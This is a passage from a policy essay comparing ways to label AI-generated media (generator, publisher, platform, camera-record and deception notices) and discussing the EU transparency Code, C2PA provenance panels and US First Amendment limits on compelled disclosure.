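No design gets all five cases right. Publishers do well with the photograph, the video and the press release, where the maker is honest, but they can do nothing about the cloned voice. Deception notices are right in all five cases, but only if someone knows the truth in time.

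### Where the designs fail

A generator cannot determine what an edit means to viewers. When it removes a passer-by from a photo, it has no information about whether that person was a stranger or the main witness to a crime. Defenders of generator notices can reply that the wording could be "modified" instead of "generated", and that the law could exempt minor edits. This would help the photographer but not the press officer, whose text might still carry a line about AI that she would delete. In practice, China's exception for users who agree to label content themselves returns the decision to the publisher.

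The cloned voice is a harder case because a forger can choose a tool that adds no spoken notice, or cut the notice off. Many hoaxers act casually and use whatever popular tool is at hand, so a fixed notice would stop some of them, but it would not stop anyone who had planned the evacuation hoax carefully.

Platforms fail mostly because they don't read the marks. In the audit for *Drowning in AI Slop*, 15 of 17 generated files carried detectable signs of AI origin. The platforms did better than in Indicator's earlier tests, but they still missed some standard marks, and some did not recognise content from other platforms' generators. Defenders can fairly call this a software problem that regulation could fix, but they can't say the same of private chats, where the evacuation clip would probably spread.

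Better detection would cause trouble for the press officer, because platforms could then use Claude's watermark to label her text "AI-generated". *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* objects to using watermarks this way on jointly written work, because doing so treats the model that produced some of the wording as the author. For now, only the providers' reluctance to share their text detectors protects her.

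Publishers' declarations leave a gap because, as Wittenberg and colleagues point out, the people likely to do the most harm are the least likely to declare anything. Defenders of declarations reply that the duty to declare is meant for organisations with a reputation to lose, and that most of the content people see from such organisations is honest.

Satirical videos can lose their label when someone reposts an excerpt. The European Commission decides whether a work is "evidently" satirical partly by where it appears and what the audience there expects. Its Code also allows the notice on such a work to appear beside the video instead of inside the frame. If someone reposts ten seconds of the mayor in the rowing boat to a general feed, the excerpt loses both the notice and the context, even though the comedian followed every rule. A small icon inside the frame would remain in the excerpt,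 and most jokes could still work with it there.

Deception notices depend on someone establishing the truth. Locals could refute the flood picture within minutes, but the evacuation message would have done its damage before the mayor's office denied it. Reviewers disagree on questions such as whether the town's flood defences work. Defenders can point out that platforms already use fact-checkers and crowd ratings, and that fingerprints can extend a decision about one copy to others. Even so, an origin notice is faster, since a platform can add it at upload without knowing whether the post is true. The two work well in sequence, with the deception notice following once the facts are clear.

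Camera records put people who can't produce one at a disadvantage. A resident who films a real flood on a ten-year-old phone will have no record, and viewers may doubt the footage as a result. A missing record isn't evidence either way, but people already draw conclusions from missing AI notices, so they will probably do the same with missing camera records.

A forger can also use an accurate record to discredit a genuine photograph. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) describes a scenario from Microsoft's report in which an attacker makes a small AI edit to a real photo and attaches a record that correctly discloses the use of AI. The disclosure then casts doubt on the whole picture. The best defence is to show what changed, which a bare "AI" notice cannot do.

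Camera records are still a good supplement because they would give photographers a way to certify pictures made without AI. Wittenberg and colleagues expect people to be particularly at risk of wrongly assuming that unlabelled content is authentic when there is no way to certify content made without AI.

The designs fail in different ways, so each can make up for some of the others' failures. Generators can mark everything and offer a notice, and publishers can decide whether to use the notice and how to word it. Platforms can add a notice when they find a mark without one, and keep notices about deception separate from notices about origin. This combination would handle the first four cases reasonably well, but residents who receive a cloned voice in a private chat would still have to check with the town hall.

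### An icon that opens the record

The EU plans to connect the layers more closely with an icon that opens a panel showing where the content came from and what AI changed. The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) calls this panel an "interactive second layer". The chairs of the drafting groups saw promising research on how such panels affect trustworthiness, but not every deployer could build one, so they proposed a plain icon first and a task force to develop the panel.

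The final Code keeps the task force, but participation is voluntary and there is no deadline. A deployer that doesn't want to wait can use the basic version of the icon and attach its own panel. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, which would be a good time to add a common panel.

For the bridge picture, the panel could work like this.

1. The app draws the icon over the picture as a button, since an icon that is only part of the pixels cannot respond to a tap.
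2. When a reader taps it, the app checks the signed record in the file or, failing that, a stored copy that the watermark points to.
3. It displays the result in plain words, such as "AI generated this whole picture", with the tool and the date if the record includes them.

Platforms would have to keep the metadata and also sign a new record for each smaller copy, as C2PA editing programs do. The new record is needed because re-encoding breaks the hash match.

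It would also have to adjust the details in the record. Suppose AI added water to part of a real photograph 4,000 pixels wide, and the record places the water between pixels 1,000 and 3,000 from the left. If the platform shrinks the picture to 1,000 pixels wide, the region should run from 250 to 750. An outline drawn from the old numbers would start at the right-hand edge of the picture and would not be visible.

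The notice also has to stay with the content when it is shared. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, the Commission recommends that the largest platforms keep labels on content that users share within the same platform. Labels are kept less reliably when content is downloaded. In the audit for *Drowning in AI Slop*, only TikTok seemed to write its own AI label consistently into downloaded files, both in the ordinary metadata and in a C2PA record.

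Screenshots need a pointer to the metadata in the picture itself, and on this point the final Code is weaker than the draft. The draft would have required providers to give each file's metadata an identifier that a watermark could refer to. It would also have required a second, publicly readable watermark in images, sound and video, naming the detector to use and identifying the metadata. The final version drops the identifier and makes a public signpost to the detector only one of several ways for providers to make their detectors work together.

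The change saves providers money, and the drafters admitted that a public watermark offers no security. But the panel needs a pointer more than security, because most people who take screenshots are not trying to get around the labelling. Without a pointer, the icon in a screenshot of the bridge picture would do nothing when clicked.

There is also no agreed vocabulary for the panel. The European Commission removed from the second draft a scheme that distinguished AI-generated from AI-assisted content, and the task force now has to find common ways to describe how AI was involved. C2PA's source types and list of actions would be a sensible starting point.

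The panel should describe the content, not its maker. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act state that marks concern how content came about, not who created it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Publishers who want credit could still supply that information. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports IPTC's view that detection results could include metadata from publishers.

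Judging by Meta's figures on taps, few people will open the panel, so the icon has to convey the main point by itself. The Code also requires this, since people must be able to recognise a notice without doing anything. The panel would mostly help journalists, suspicious readers and honest makers. The newspaper photographer could use it to show that AI removed one passer-by and changed nothing else.

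### Objections to notices as policy

Wittenberg and colleagues warn that people may start to overlook notices as the novelty fades, an effect known as "banner blindness". Frequent notices might also make AI content seem normal. The Commission's guidelines mention the same danger for messages telling people they are talking to a chatbot.

This objection is strongest against putting a notice on everything. Suppose someone scrolls past 300 posts a day, of which 90 are AI-made and 9 could pass for records of real events. A rule like China's would produce up to 90 notices, and one limited to deep fakes would produce 9. If all 90 posts also carry marks, a curious viewer can still check the other 81. So nearly all AI content should carry marks, with notices only on the part that could fool someone, though somebody has to decide which part that is.

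The experiments on disclosure found that makers lose trust and attention when they disclose AI use. A panel that shows how little AI did might reduce this loss for small edits, but it would not help an illustrator whose work is fully AI-made. The case for a notice on such work has to be that viewers' interest in knowing outweighs the maker's loss, which is convincing for a picture of a flood but much less so for a picture of a dragon.

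The Code gives small firms some relief by letting them use the free icon, buy marks and detectors from other companies, and rely on tests the supplier has already run. Developers of open-source systems can meet the duty to forbid the removal of marks by advising against it in their documentation. Trade associations may also write common rules for their sector.

The remaining burden is mostly paperwork. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, advises companies to list the AI-assisted text they publish, check whether it concerns a matter of public interest, and document the human review, because an informal review is hard to prove. The Code is more lenient, calling for the name of whoever is responsible and an outline of the review process, but not a record of each review. A two-person news site could meet that with a single page, though its lawyer might still recommend more documentation.

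Notices that exist only as pixels are less accessible than ordinary text, which is a reason to have platforms show notices in their interfaces. It is also another reason for platforms to read marks. When a reader takes a screenshot of a post, a text notice becomes part of the image, but a platform that finds the watermark can restore the notice as text. Signatories to the Code commit to accessible icons, including high-contrast ones for colour-blind people. But according to the Commission's guidelines, the AI Act's transparency rules add no accessibility duties beyond those in existing law, so content outside the scope of those laws may reach blind users without any notice they can perceive.

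In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court took a stricter view of notices that California had imposed on pregnancy centres.

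In October 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content after the maker of a parody video sued. The law required a disclosure in text so large that it would have filled his whole screen. The judge let stand the requirement that audio-only messages include a spoken disclosure, which suggests that courts may also accept required notices on cloned voices.

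These cases suggest that the designs carry different legal risks. A generator that offers its users a notice forces nobody to speak, and "AI-generated" on a commercial product's output resembles the factual labels that the Supreme Court allowed in *Zauderer*. A compulsory notice on a comedian's own video is much riskier, and a law that forced people to call their own posts misleading would be riskier still. Platforms may add such notices voluntarily, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Court treated their choices about what to show in a feed as expression that the First Amendment can protect. So in the US, deception notices are better left to platforms than required by law.

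The last objection comes from Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, whose report for Mozilla rated notices "low" and marks "fair", and warned that notices can overload people with information and deepen mistrust. But their rating concerns notices used alone. They recommend combining marks with accessible detectors where people create and distribute content, and teaching people what the results mean. This is close to having platforms turn marks into notices, and viewers would still need a notice because most will never open a detector.

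Their point about harm that has already happened is harder to answer. If someone makes a fake nude of a classmate, even a perfect icon linked to a perfect record does not help her.
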